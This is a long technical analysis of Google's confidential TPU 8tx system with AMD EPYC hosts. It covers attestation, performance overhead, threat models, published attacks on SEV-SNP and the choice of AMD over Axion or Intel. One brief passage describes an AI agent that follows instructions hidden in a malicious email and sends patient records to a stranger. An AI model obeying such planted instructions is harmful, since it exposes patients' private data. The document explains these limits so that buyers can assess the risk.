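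Google's software first creates a VM. As the VM loads, the Secure Processor gives it a key and computes the launch measurement. SEV-SNP does this for every VM.

The VM then adds its TPUs. AMD's statement does cover this step for TPU 8tx, but only in outline. The system has to check every accelerator. If each host has four TPUs, a model on 64 chips needs 16 hosts, at least 16 VMs and 64 device checks. One TPU with outdated firmware would be enough reason to hold back the whole group, because every chip handles part of each answer.

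Before the hospital sends its data, it asks the VM for evidence, usually by sending a fresh random number. The VM creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one, and puts a fingerprint of the public key and the random number into the report field that it may fill in itself. The hospital checks the report's signature, the firmware version, the policy and the launch measurement, which it compares with the value for software it has approved. The random number lets the hospital confirm that the report is new, and the public key lets it encrypt messages that only this VM can read.

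Google has not published how a customer would verify the TPUs. The VM could pass on each TPU's report, or the hospital could check only the VM and rely on its software to reject any TPU that fails. The second option is simpler, especially with 64 chips, but the hospital then has to know exactly what that software accepts. Peddie (2026), in *AMD extends Epyc across AI infrastructure*, advises buyers to ask about the attestation process, threat model, key ownership, firmware policy and recovery procedures.

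The developer now goes through the same checks. It has stored the encrypted weights in Google's cloud and kept the key. If the report passes the checks, a key service that the developer controls encrypts this key for the VM and sends it. If the report shows the wrong software, the service doesn't send the key, and anyone who copies the stored weights can't decrypt them. This is also general practice, and key ownership is probably the most important item on Peddie's list. If Google ran the key service and decided when to release the key, the developer would have to trust Google again, and the attestation would add much less protection.

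The VM uses the key to decrypt the weights in its private memory, then sends them to the TPUs. AMD says the weights stay encrypted in host memory and on the way to the accelerator. The memory controller encrypts them in host memory, and IDE encrypts them in transit if TPU 8tx follows the standards. The weights then arrive in HBM, where AMD promises isolation.

The hospital sends the patient's file only now, encrypting it with the public key in the report so that nothing between the hospital and the VM can read it. In an ordinary cloud service, the machine that distributes incoming requests often decrypts them, and they travel the rest of the way under the provider's control. A confidential service has to avoid this. No published description of TPU 8tx includes where requests are decrypted.

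The TPUs process the file and write the summary. The summary returns through the VM's memory, where the VM encrypts it for the hospital. If the system moves a KV cache from HBM to the host's memory in the meantime, the VM's key protects it there. The same cache would need separate encryption on a disk. AMD stresses that SEV protects only data in use, and strongly recommends encrypting the whole disk. Peddie likewise tells security teams to examine the boundaries around logs, storage and networking.

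When the session ends, Google's software shuts down the VM. Discarding the VM's key is enough to make any private memory left on the host unreadable. If the TPUs' HBM isn't encrypted, though, the weights and the last patient's file stay there until the system overwrites them, which it has to do before another customer gets the chip. Overwriting 216 GB takes about 33 milliseconds at the HBM's full speed. Neither company has described this step.

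### Confidential GPUs and the "near-zero" penalty

TechRadar reports Google's claim that the protection has a "near-zero performance penalty". *Google launches two new TPUs for long-context AI and hardware-level data security* (Williams, 2026) also reports the claim, describing almost no loss of speed. Google has published no measurements to support it and hasn't said what it compared. The fair test would run the same model on the same TPU 8tx with the protection on and off. A comparison with TPU 8t would be misleading, because the gain from Boardfly could hide a loss from encryption.

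Confidential GPUs help show where such a penalty comes from. Nvidia's H100, the first GPU with this kind of protection, came out before processors could give a device direct access to a VM's private memory, so it uses an encrypted bounce buffer. Software on the host encrypts the data and copies them to shared memory, and the GPU fetches and decrypts them. On Google Cloud, the confidential version of the H100 runs with Intel hosts, whose TDX technology does roughly the same job as SEV-SNP. The H100 doesn't encrypt its HBM. Nvidia relies instead on access controls in the chip and on the difficulty of probing memory inside the package. The most natural reading of AMD's description is that the TPU takes the same approach.

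Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, can use the direct route on hosts that support it. It also encrypts the NVLink connections between GPUs. Google and AMD have not claimed the same for Boardfly. Nvidia advertises nearly the same throughput with and without the protection, so Google's claim for the TPU is not unusual.

The claim is likely to hold if Google leaves HBM unencrypted. In the earlier example, each chip needed about 15 milliseconds per token to read 100 GB of weights from HBM, and the protection would add nothing to that time. Only traffic with the host would slow down, and there is very little of it. The hospital's 40-kilobyte file would take an extra 8 microseconds even if one core had to encrypt it in software at 5 GB/s. If the protection also added a fixed delay of 20 microseconds to each token, the slowdown would be about 0.1%, which the hospital would not notice in a summary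 that takes several seconds to write.

The slowdown is larger when the TPUs' steps are short and the host and TPUs exchange many messages. If a small model needs 3 milliseconds per token, and each token requires 10 messages that each take 20 microseconds longer, the slowdown is nearly 7%. These delays are illustrative assumptions, not measurements. A claim of "near-zero" overhead can therefore hold for a large model but not for a small one on the same machine.

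The method affects the speed of large transfers even more. Filling a TPU's HBM takes 3.4 seconds over an unprotected link. With IDE, the hardware encrypts the traffic as it passes, and most of the slowdown comes from the extra bytes that let each end detect tampering. If these took up 5% of the link, the transfer would take 3.6 seconds. With a bounce buffer and one core encrypting at 5 GB/s, it would take 43 seconds. Using more cores would shorten this but leave fewer for other work.

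A 43-second wait wouldn't bother a customer who starts the service once a week, but it might bother a bank whose agents pause and resume all day. Moving a 10 GB KV cache out of HBM and back takes about a third of a second over the direct link, but 4 seconds through the single-core bounce buffer. If TPU 8tx has the direct access that AMD describes, it should avoid most of this delay. Google could show whether it does by publishing times for loading a model, resuming an agent and generating text, with the protection on and off.

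## What the protection does not cover, and what attacks on AMD's technology have shown

A threat model defines which attackers a system should stop and which it leaves to other defences. Google and AMD have not published one for TPU 8tx. AMD has published one for SEV-SNP, the technology that protects the host's memory, and *AMD SEV-SNP: A Confidential Computing Primer* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains it in detail. The table applies AMD's threat model to the hospital that rents TPU 8tx.

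| Possible attacker | Should the protection stop them? | What they could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Another customer on the same server | Yes | Exploit an unpatched flaw, or learn a little from shared parts of the processor |
| A cloud administrator, or an intruder who controls the hypervisor | Yes, from reading or secretly changing memory | Stop the service; watch timing and traffic |
| Someone with physical access | Partly | Attach equipment to a running server |
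| Someone who exploits a flaw in the hospital's own software | No | Read whatever that software can read |
| AMD or Google, as chip makers | No | Build in a weakness, or overlook one |

A technician who steals a memory module or a switched-off server gets encrypted data at most. But the threat model excludes attacks by someone who attaches equipment to a running server, so preventing them depends on the building's physical security.

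A cloud provider usually runs the hypervisor and owns the data center. Asad and colleagues point out that SEV-SNP's design treats the provider as untrusted in the first role but trusted in the second. With TPU 8tx, Google also designs the TPU and presumably writes its firmware. The hospital therefore still has to trust Google's chip designers and data center guards, even though it no longer has to trust Google's administrators.

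The hardware can't stop the hospital's own software from misusing data. If an agent reads a malicious email and follows instructions hidden in it to send patient records to a stranger, every memory check passes because the agent is allowed to read those records.

An administrator can also learn from side channels, which are signals that encryption leaves visible, such as timing and the use of shared caches. If the TPUs produce a token every 15 milliseconds and a summary takes 4.5 seconds, the administrator can infer that it is about 300 tokens long. Other side channels can reveal much more, including encryption keys. In *SNPeek*, a response to researchers who built a toolkit for measuring such leaks, AMD called them known and out of scope. It took the same position in *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* and advised developers to use constant-time code, whose running time doesn't depend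 on secret values. Zen 5, the core design in fifth-generation EPYC, adds some protection with Ciphertext Hiding, which keeps the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted form of a VM's memory.

### What researchers have shown against SEV-SNP

The attacks in the next table target the host processor or its memory, not the TPU. The hospital's files and the developer's weights pass through the host on their way to the TPU, so a host that leaks data would expose them.

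| Attack and year of publication | Access needed | Fifth-generation EPYC | AMD's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM, 2024 | Physical, or administrator access if the memory modules are unlocked | Not on AMD's list of affected chips | Firmware fix for the third and fourth generations |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Physical | The device fits only older DDR4 memory | No fix planned |
| RMPocalypse, 2025 | Control of the hypervisor | Affected | Firmware fix |
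| TEE.fail, 2025 | Physical | Very probably the generation tested | No fix planned |
| StackWarp, 2026 | Control of the host | Affected | Fix available since mid-2025 |
| Fabricked, 2026 | Control of the host | Affected | Firmware fix since November 2025 |
| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse, 2026 | Control of the host and its firmware | The first step does not work | Security notice for the first step; no action on the second |
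| Code execution on the Secure Processor, 2026 | Physical | Affected | Precautionary fix since November 2025 |

Attacks that need only control of the host's software are the most damaging to AMD's claims, because SEV-SNP is meant to stop them. Several have targeted the server as it starts and sets up its defences. RMPocalypse let the hypervisor control the initial contents of the Reverse Map Table, which records who owns each page of memory. *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020*, from the server maker Thomas-Krenn, describes a flaw of this kind and lists the third, fourth and fifth EPYC generations as affected.

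*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) showed that a malicious host could mislead the Secure Processor during start-up by changing how data travel inside the chip. The host could then read and write the VM's memory at will and forge attestation reports. Tom's Hardware reports that the attack worked every time and needed no code inside the victim's VM. On an unpatched TPU 8tx host, such an attacker could copy patient files and decrypted weights from the VM's memory before they reached the TPU.

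AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) describes a milder problem, a possible loss of integrity on some Zen 5 products. AMD assumed that no data would leak when it scored the severity at 5.9 out of 10, but the researchers reported reading the VM's memory. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes a related attack that made the Secure Processor write values the attacker chose. The links between parts of the chip have therefore been a weak point more than once.

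*StackWarp*, by Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, describes an attack on a VM while it is running. The attacker changes an undocumented processor setting to corrupt the stack pointer, the value a program uses to find its place in its working memory. According to The Hacker News, this lets a malicious host run its own code inside the VM and gain higher privileges there. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers described stealing keys and passwords. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* rates the flaw 3.2 out of 10, or 4.6 on a newer scale. A buyer who relies only on AMD's scores to decide how urgently to patch could badly underestimate both StackWarp and Fabricked.

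TPU 8tx should have both fixes, because AMD released them about a year before Google announced the system. Google also has reason to keep this processor generation patched, because Google Cloud already uses fifth-generation EPYC with SEV in its Confidential G4 machines. The hospital can check for the fixes itself, because AMD's two bulletins give the minimum values that a patched host must show in its attestation report. For Turin, the minimum firmware value is 5. The minimum value for microcode (the processor's own low-level, updatable program) is 51 in hexadecimal, or 4E for the dense version of the chip. The hospital's software can refuse to send data if either value is lower.

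### Why an old chip can't normally pose as a patched one

That check works only if a host with old firmware can't produce a report that shows the new values. To prevent such false reports, AMD uses a signing key that depends on the firmware version. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes this method and an attack that breaks it on third-generation EPYC.

Each chip has its own secret root seed. The chip derives a value for each firmware version by repeatedly applying a hash, a function that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. In simplified form, for versions 0 to 255,

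s(255) = root seed, and s(v − 1) = H(s(v)),

where H is the hash and s(v) is the value from which version v gets its signing key. Firmware at version 4 receives s(4). It can calculate s(3) and s(2), but not s(5), because that would require reversing the hash. An attacker who takes over version 4 can therefore forge reports for version 4 and below, and a customer who insists on version 5 can reject them.

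Anyone who obtains the root seed can calculate all the values. Shen and Qin extracted it from an EPYC 7413 using software alone. Their MilanLaunchy attack let them run their own code on the Secure Processor. Their BadFuse attack then used that access to recover the seed, which the chip protects against reading but not writing. With the seed, they could sign reports for any firmware version, including ones AMD hasn't released.

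The flaw behind MilanLaunchy is in code that AMD built permanently into the chip, so an attacker can always return to the old, vulnerable firmware. AMD published a security notice about MilanLaunchy in May 2026. An AMD expert saw no need to act on BadFuse because it depends on MilanLaunchy, which itself uses a flaw AMD disclosed in 2021. This response is weak for owners of third-generation chips, since the researchers had shown the two working together.

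Fifth-generation chips block MilanLaunchy by checking the firmware again after decrypting it. Shen and Qin tested only the third generation, so it is unclear whether the fifth also has the weakness behind BadFuse. With MilanLaunchy blocked, an attacker would need another way to run code on the Secure Processor. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes one that requires physical access, and lists fifth-generation EPYC among the products that received a fix. It is not known whether this method would have exposed the root seed on those chips.

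The developer in the earlier example can reduce this risk by releasing its key only to fifth-generation chips. A report forged with a seed from an older chip would then fail the check, even if it showed new firmware.

### Why physical access matters

The Reverse Map Table can block only requests that pass through the processor, so a device on the wires between processor and memory bypasses its checks. The data on those wires is encrypted, but it can still be useful to an attacker.

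SEV-SNP uses deterministic encryption, so the same value at the same address always produces the same encrypted bytes. If the hospital's software stores each patient's test result, positive or negative, at the same address, and nothing else in that small block of memory changes, an observer sees only two encrypted patterns. An observer who knows one patient's result can then work out all the others without the encryption key.

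The encryption also lacks integrity and freshness checks, which would detect altered or outdated data from the data themselves. This is the central criticism in a dissertation by Wilke, one of the BadRAM researchers. SEV-SNP relies on access rules to prevent replay, so an attacker who gets around them can put old encrypted data back. Storing a counter and a check value with each block could detect this, but it would use extra memory and slow down every access.

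In the BadRAM attack, researchers made a memory module report a false size. This let them get around the access rules, forge attestation reports and insert backdoors into protected VMs. They put the cost of the equipment at less than $10, according to ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data*. The physical access could be brief, and the rest of the attack ran in software. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* adds that an administrator might not need physical access at all if the module doesn't lock its size information.

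AMD fixed BadRAM with firmware that checks for false memory sizes when the server starts, and the attestation report now shows whether the machine passed. Battering RAM gets past that check because its device stays inactive during start-up and misdirects memory requests later. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) accepts that the attack could compromise a VM's confidentiality and integrity, but places it outside the threat model. The researchers built the device for DDR4 memory, which third-generation EPYC is the only generation with SEV-SNP to use. Fifth-generation EPYC uses DDR5, which is faster and harder to tamper with in this way but does not change the encryption.

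TEE.fail is the most relevant physical attack for TPU 8tx because it works on DDR5. SecurityWeek reports that researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Institute of Technology placed a device between the processor and memory to record the encrypted traffic. They extracted private signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, according to The Hacker News (2025). The attack worked even though OpenSSL's code was constant-time and Ciphertext Hiding was switched on. AMD introduced Ciphertext Hiding with Zen 5, so the test machine was very probably a fifth-generation EPYC.

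TEE.fail did more damage on Intel's processors, where the researchers also obtained keys for signing attestation reports. SecurityWeek notes that an attacker could use such keys to undermine Nvidia's confidential GPUs. This matters for any system that, like TPU 8tx, protects an accelerator through its host. Shen and Qin report that TEE.fail exposed secrets inside a VM on AMD's processors, but they do not report that it yielded AMD's own signing key.

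The Hacker News found no evidence that criminals had used TEE.fail. The researchers suggested software countermeasures, which would probably add a lot of overhead. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out a fix because physical attacks are out of scope. Yet AMD fixed BadRAM and the later physical attack on the Secure Processor. AMD probably treated these attacks differently because firmware can check a memory module's size or fix a vulnerability in other firmware, but it can't change how the hardware encrypts memory.

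### Customers' own data centres, and Oracle

These attacks matter more because Google plans to let selected customers install TPU 8tx on their own premises, outside Google's guarded buildings. Oracle, a rival cloud company, also said recently that it would offer TPUs, though TechRadar doesn't say whether that includes TPU 8tx. TechRadar adds that Lohmeyer's argument about a lower risk from physical operators extends to third-party buildings.

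The argument holds for most of what an on-site operator might ordinarily do. A technician who copies a disk, takes home a memory module or logs in to the hypervisor could expose the records on an ordinary server, but gets nothing readable from a protected one, provided the customer has encrypted the disk. Stealing the records, which could otherwise take minutes and leave little trace, now requires special equipment and access to a running server.

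The protection is much weaker against an operator with time, skill and a reason to attack. TEE.fail shows that such a person can extract secrets from the generation of processor that TPU 8tx uses, and AMD doesn't intend to prevent this kind of attack. Lohmeyer's claim that the risk is lower is therefore accurate, but the host can't fully meet his broader goal of privacy from the infrastructure itself if the infrastructure includes the people who handle the machines.

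The location also changes who the likely attacker is. In Google's building, the hospital and the developer both worry about Google's staff. If a bank installs TPU 8tx in its own building, it has little reason to attack its own customer records, but the developer has to worry about the bank's staff, who can work on the machine in private for weeks. SEV-SNP assumes that whoever houses the hardware won't do this, so the developer needs a contract, inspections and tamper-evident equipment as well as encryption. At Oracle, both the customer and the developer would depend on Oracle's guards.

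One compromised host may be enough to steal a whole model. In the session described earlier, each VM creates a private key, and the developer encrypts the key to the weights so that only that VM can decrypt it. If every VM receives the same weights key, an attacker who extracted one VM's private key could recover the weights key and decrypt the stored copy of the model. TEE.fail recovered private keys of a similar kind. An attacker who instead copied the weights from memory might have to tap 16 hosts for a model on 64 TPUs, since each host would hold a sixteenth of the weights. Encrypting each host's share with a separate key would limit the loss from one stolen private key, so developers have reason to ask whether Google's system supports this.

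Attestation can show that a chip is genuine and identify the individual chip, but it doesn't reveal where the machine is. A genuine chip in an attacker's laboratory gives an equally valid report. Google could supply a list of the chips in each approved building, and the developer could refuse to give its key to any other chip. This would stop someone from moving the job to a laboratory machine, but it wouldn't stop an attack inside an approved building.

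### What a buyer still can't check

TechRadar noted on 15 November 2026 that key security details remained unpublished and that, according to Google's documentation, customers still couldn't attach TPUs to Confidential VMs. The documentation may have covered only the systems customers could rent at the time, since TPU 8tx was not yet available, but buyers still had no documented configuration to test. Three days later, Peddie advised buyers to confirm which protections apply to their region and machine type.

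The main gaps are these:

- The threat model. AMD's model covers the host, but buyers need one for the whole system, including the TPU and the network. It should say whether Google treats physical attacks as out of scope in customers' buildings too.
- Control of the keys. A developer needs to know whether it can run its own key service, and who holds the keys that sign the TPU's attestation reports. If Google can sign a report for any device it likes, the report proves only that Google vouches for the device.
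- Firmware policy. Google has not said who approves TPU firmware, how fast it installs AMD's fixes, or whether a customer can refuse an update. For machines on a customer's premises, it is also unclear whether Google or the customer would run the hypervisor and install the updates.
- Protection of HBM. Google has not said whether the TPU encrypts it or relies on isolation alone.
- Protection of traffic between TPUs. If Google doesn't encrypt the data that cross Boardfly, an on-site attacker might tap a cable and never need to touch the AMD host. For a large model in someone else's building, this may be the most important question on the list.
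- An independent audit. Google's experts have reviewed AMD's firmware, but Google is selling the combined system and can't serve as its independent auditor. A useful audit would cover the TPU's firmware, its isolation and its connection to the host, and would be available for customers to read.

Google could easily answer the first three questions, since they concern policy and don't require it to reveal how the TPU works inside. It could answer the next two with a yes or no in a specification. An audit takes longer, and a bank or hospital that needs one for its regulator may have to wait for it before putting real records on the system.

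## Why Google chose AMD EPYC over its own Arm processor

Google has not directly explained why it chose EPYC over Axion for TPU 8tx. The closest thing to an explanation is Lohmeyer's remark in AMD's statement, quoted by Gibson, that Google was bringing hardware-enforced confidential computing to cloud TPUs by pairing EPYC processors with the TPU architecture. He didn't say whether Axion could have done the same.

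Google's own Arm processor, Axion, very probably could not run protected virtual machines, because its core lacks the necessary hardware. AMD has sold processors with that hardware for years. Google probably chose AMD's processor over other outside processors partly because of its experience with AMD, the software its customers already run and the launch schedule.

### The hosts of earlier TPUs

Google's choice of Axion hosts in April was a surprise. Google had previously used x86 processors as TPU hosts, according to ServeTheHome, so it was switching both to Arm and to its own processors. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* noted at the time that both new systems excluded AMD and Intel. Google may also have used AMD hosts before. Users of rented TPU v4 machines, from four generations earlier, have posted hardware listings that show second-generation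 EPYC chips.

TPU 8t and TPU 8i keep their Axion hosts, as the comparison in Tom's Hardware shows, so Google has returned to x86 for one specialised system and has not announced a move away from Arm. Google already had drivers and management software for TPUs on x86 servers, which probably made returning easier than adopting x86 for the first time.

The change may also affect the number of host processors. xpu.pub's *Google TPUv8* says Google used to provide one for every four TPUs, a ratio that fits Boardfly's four-chip boards. TPU 8i has one Axion processor for every two TPUs. If TPU 8tx returns to the old ratio, a model on 64 TPUs would need 16 host processors instead of 32. There would be fewer processors to check and patch, but each would have to supply twice as many TPUs with work.

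### What Axion lacks

The table combines Google Cloud's *Supported configurations*, which lists the machines on which customers can run Confidential VMs, with dates from the product's *Release notes*. TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) is Intel's counterpart to AMD's SEV.

| Processor | Protection offered | Generally available | With an accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD third generation | SEV; SEV-SNP | June 2022; June 2024 | No |
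| AMD fourth generation | SEV | September 2024 | No |
| AMD fifth generation (Turin) | SEV | June 2025 | One Nvidia RTX PRO 6000, August 2026 |
| Intel Sapphire Rapids | TDX | September 2024 | One Nvidia H100, July 2025 |
| Intel Granite Rapids | TDX | Preview only, from July 2026 | No |
| Google Axion | None | – | – |

The Axion machines that Google rents out, C4A and N4A, are not on the list. TechRadar rightly treats this as a strong hint about the choice of host. But according to the same page, TPUs can't be attached to any Confidential VM, including those on AMD and Intel processors. When Google began work on TPU 8tx, EPYC was a suitable processor, but Google had no public product that combined one with a TPU.

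Axion's design is better evidence than a missing product, which could simply reflect low demand, because the design limits what Google could have offered. Axion uses Arm's Neoverse V2 core, according to TechRadar. Arm licenses its core designs to companies such as Google, which build their own chips around them. Arm has an equivalent of SEV-SNP called the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), but it depends on hardware that Neoverse V2 does not have.

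CCA protects a virtual machine by placing it in a "realm". Arm processors have long been able to divide memory between a normal world, which runs ordinary software, and a secure world for things like cryptographic keys. CCA adds a world for realms and another for the most trusted firmware. A table records which of the four worlds each page of physical memory belongs to, and the hardware checks it on every access. The hypervisor runs in the normal world, so the hardware blocks it from reading or writing a realm's pages. The hypervisor can still start the realm, give it processor time and stop it.

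The table doesn't record which realm owns a page, so a small piece of trusted firmware, the Realm Management Monitor, keeps realms apart by controlling the tables that translate their addresses. To give a realm another page of memory, the hypervisor must go through the monitor, which checks that no other realm is using that page. In SEV-SNP, the hardware table records which virtual machine owns each page. CCA customers therefore have to trust more firmware for this separation, although the monitor is small enough for outsiders to examine closely. CCA also provides encrypted memory and signed attestation reports, and a later extension admits devices through TDISP, the same procedure AMD's technology uses.

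All of this rests on the Realm Management Extension, an addition to Arm's instruction set and memory hardware. Neoverse V2 implements version 9.0 of the Arm architecture, which predates the extension. Neoverse V3, which Arm announced in 2024, was its first server core to support CCA. Google can't add the missing checks to Axion with a firmware update, because the processor has to perform them on every memory access. (The newer N4A machines use another core, Neoverse N3. Google offers no confidential version of those either, and it has not said that any TPU host uses that core.)

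Besides using a newer core, Google would have to make the circuits that connect the chip to memory and PCIe devices apply the same checks, and write and test the firmware. Vahdat wrote in April that hardware takes much longer to develop than software, and that Google had planned for the demand behind TPU 8i several years in advance. Google describes this project's timeline in months, which would not have left enough time to redesign Axion.

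Google could have used Arm sooner by building something like Amazon's Nitro Enclaves around Axion. Nitro Enclaves are isolated virtual machines that Amazon offers on its own Graviton processors, including ones without CCA. Amazon's hypervisor and security chips enforce the isolation, and Amazon signs the attestation reports. With a similar design from Google, the hospital would have had to trust Google's hypervisor, and TPU 8tx is supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

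Google seems to have had other priorities when it chose Axion for the April systems. Vahdat said that TPU 8t and TPU 8i would offer bare-metal access, which lets customers use the hardware without a hypervisor and the delays it adds. AMD's SEV protects virtual machines, and Google's documentation excludes bare-metal machines from its SEV offerings on fourth- and fifth-generation EPYC, so TPU 8tx probably can't offer bare-metal access with SEV switched on.

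### Google's experience with AMD's protection

Google began testing Confidential VMs on second-generation EPYC in July 2020 and made them generally available that December, according to Google Cloud. It introduced SEV-SNP in 2024 and brought SEV to Turin in June 2025. By the time Google announced TPU 8tx, it had been running AMD's protection for more than six years and had built other products on it, including Confidential Space, which lets several parties combine sensitive data without revealing it to each other.

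This experience includes handling firmware changes and security vulnerabilities as well as starting encrypted virtual machines. In October 2025, a firmware update changed the format of AMD's attestation reports, and Google had to warn customers that their checking software might break. Google Cloud also recorded AMD vulnerabilities in August 2024, October 2025 and April 2026. Each time, Google had to identify the affected machines, install a fix and tell customers. It would need the same routines for a confidential Axion, and its customers would have to learn to check a new kind of report.

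Google has also reviewed the security of AMD's processors. In 2022, its Project Zero and cloud security teams published a review of the firmware in AMD's Secure Processor, using source code that AMD had given them. The review covered third-generation EPYC, and AMD fixed the flaws the teams found. In early 2025, Google researchers disclosed a weakness in how several generations of AMD processors check microcode signatures. Someone who controlled the host could load altered microcode and undermine SEV-SNP. In its November statement, AMD cited deep reviews by Google's security experts as a reason for confidence, according to TechRadar.

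These reviews make it more likely that Google understands the risks, but they don't show that the combined system is safe. The 2022 review could not have covered Turin's method for admitting accelerators to protected memory because AMD had not yet released it. Attacks published since then, including Fabricked and StackWarp, exposed serious flaws in a technology that Google had already studied closely.

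TechRadar argues that the credibility of confidential computing depends on how many years people have spent attacking it. This is a persuasive explanation of Google's choice. A bank's security team can read published attacks on SEV-SNP and check whether AMD has fixed them. A confidential Axion would have had no such record at launch, and the absence of known attacks would have been little evidence that the chip was secure.

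The experience is also narrower than AMD's long history at Google suggests. Google Cloud offers SEV-SNP only on third-generation EPYC. Its Turin machines use plain SEV, which encrypts memory but lacks SEV-SNP's protection against replay and remapping. According to Google Cloud, customers using SEV-SNP can verify the machine at any time by requesting a report directly from the AMD Secure Processor. With plain SEV, they verify it at startup through a virtual security chip that Google provides.

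The closest existing product to TPU 8tx, a G4 machine with a Turin host and one Nvidia GPU, uses plain SEV, which is some evidence that TPU 8tx does not use SEV-SNP. AMD's description of direct access to protected memory still favours SEV-SNP, because AMD's method for such access requires it. If TPU 8tx does use SEV-SNP, Google is introducing both SEV-SNP on Turin and confidential TPUs in the same product, and it has no public track record with either. The hospital should ask Google whether it is getting SEV or SEV-SNP.

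Google's existing confidential GPU machines are also much smaller. Each has one GPU, and according to Google's documentation, customers can't join them into clusters. To run the largest models, TPU 8tx has to protect data across many hosts and accelerators. Google's experience with EPYC would have shortened the work on each host, but the connections between hosts needed a new solution.

### Private AI Compute and the claim to be first

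Google had already combined TPUs with AMD's security technology in Private AI Compute, a service it introduced in November 2025. The service runs Gemini models in Google's data centres for phone features such as summaries of recordings. A phone can't hold the largest models, so it sends the data to a protected environment that Google's staff are not supposed to be able to access. According to Google's technical brief, the service uses TPUs as accelerators and an AMD-based trusted execution environment that encrypts memory and isolates it from the host.

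Google had already combined TPUs with AMD's protection about a year before TPU 8tx, which limits what "first" can mean in AMD's announcement. However, AMD's claim is about a *cloud* TPU system, and Lohmeyer also says "cloud TPUs", Google's name for the TPUs it rents out. A bank can't rent Private AI Compute and load its own model onto it, so TPU 8tx can still be the first product of its kind for cloud customers.

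TPU 8tx's hardware protection may also be a technical first, depending on how the older service, Private AI Compute, protected its TPUs. If that service relied on locked-down servers and restricted software, TPU 8tx extends hardware protection to the TPU itself. If the service already checked each TPU in the way AMD describes for TPU 8tx, the novelty is mainly commercial.

NCC Group, an outside security company, audited Private AI Compute in 2025 and found that Google had strongly limited the risk of exposing users' data, unless Google as an organisation decided to expose it. The audit also found weaknesses in the attestation system that could let an attacker disrupt the service. Phone owners already trust Google with their email and photographs and may accept a system that guards mainly against outsiders and dishonest employees, but a government that rents TPU 8tx may want protection from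 Google as an organisation.

Private AI Compute may help explain Google's choice of AMD. Engineers who had spent a year running TPUs alongside AMD's protected environments would have had working software and a list of known problems. It is unclear how much of that work Google reused.

### An independent company at the root of trust

Using AMD also gives customers a company other than Google to rely on. With an Axion host, Google would design the processor, write its firmware, run the hypervisor and guard the data centre. It would probably also issue the certificates that prove the processor is genuine. A hospital worried about Google would then be relying on a report that Google had signed about its own chip. With SEV-SNP, the certificate chain leads to AMD, which doesn't run the data centre and would damage its whole server business if it helped a cloud provider forge a report.

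This matters more when Google places its TPUs in other companies' buildings. A model developer could check the host there without asking Google or the building's owner to vouch for it. TechRadar observes that this gives AMD a central role in the arrangement.

This independence is better understood as an advantage of EPYC than as the reason Google needed it. There is no evidence that it decided Google's choice, and Amazon's customers accept attestation reports that Amazon signs for its own hardware. The independence is also incomplete, because Google still makes the TPU and has not said who signs the TPU's reports. If the host used plain SEV with Google's virtual security chip, AMD would play a much smaller part in the customer's check.

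### x86 software

AMD lists x86 software compatibility among the benefits of TPU 8tx. In the same statement, Lohmeyer mentions privacy and low latency but not x86. AMD has an interest in promoting x86 compatibility because it sells x86 processors and competes with Arm designs.

The programs that run on the TPU itself don't depend on the host, because a compiler translates the model into TPU instructions whether the host is EPYC or Axion. The common frameworks for building and serving models also work on the Axion systems. Vahdat lists JAX, PyTorch, vLLM and others as supported on both TPU 8t and TPU 8i. A company that uses only these tools would gain little from an x86 host. The hospital would gain nothing if it used a finished service, because its own software would never run on the host.

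The customers who benefit have other programs that must run inside the protected machine. A bank might have an agent that calls a pricing library from an outside supplier that provides only an x86 version. The bank can't recompile the library for Arm without its source code. It could run the library on Arm through an emulator, which translates the instructions as the program runs, but this is slower and adds another large program the bank must trust. It could also leave the library on a separate x86 machine, but the confidential data would have to travel there and back, and that machine would need its own protection.

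Reinforcement learning creates a similar need. If a company trains an agent to repair its software, the host may have to compile and run thousands of attempted repairs. If the software is for x86 servers, running the repairs on Arm can give different results than running them on x86.

Regulated customers also have to approve the software they run. Recompiling a program for Arm changes its fingerprint in the attestation report, even if its behaviour stays the same. The bank would have to test the new version, approve it and update the rules that release its keys. A customer whose TPU software already runs on x86 hosts from an earlier generation can avoid some of this work.

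Google reported in 2025 that it had converted about 30,000 of its own applications to run on Arm. But it had the source code and could build tools to automate the work. Many banks and government departments can't do the same for software they bought, so compatibility with x86 software makes TPU 8tx easier to sell to them. An Intel processor would have offered the same advantage, so compatibility doesn't explain why Google needed AMD.

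### Why AMD and not Intel

Intel was a realistic alternative. Google's first confidential GPUs combined Intel's TDX with Nvidia's H100, as Google Cloud's *From clicks to clusters* explains. Google's researchers had also spent nine months reviewing the first version of TDX, and reported ten confirmed vulnerabilities in 2023. Google's close knowledge of AMD's firmware is therefore weaker evidence of why it chose AMD over Intel than of why it chose AMD over Axion.

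On paper, Intel's TDX even has an advantage over AMD's SEV-SNP for machines outside Google's buildings. Google Cloud says TDX adds some defence against attackers with physical access, including those who try to alter, move or alias the contents of memory. SEV-SNP relies on access rules for much of this protection. In practice the advantage is uncertain, because the TEE.fail attack did more damage on Intel's processors than on AMD's.

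Timing is a more convincing reason. To let a TPU read protected memory directly, Google needed a processor that could check devices and admit them. Turin has this feature, and Intel introduced its version, TDX Connect, with the Xeon 6 family, which includes Granite Rapids. Google had offered protected virtual machines on Turin since June 2025, but TDX on Granite Rapids entered public preview only on 31 July 2026, just over three months before Google announced TPU 8tx. With the older Intel processor that hosts the H100, Google would have had to use encrypted bounce buffers, which would have made the "near-zero" performance penalty it claims harder to achieve.

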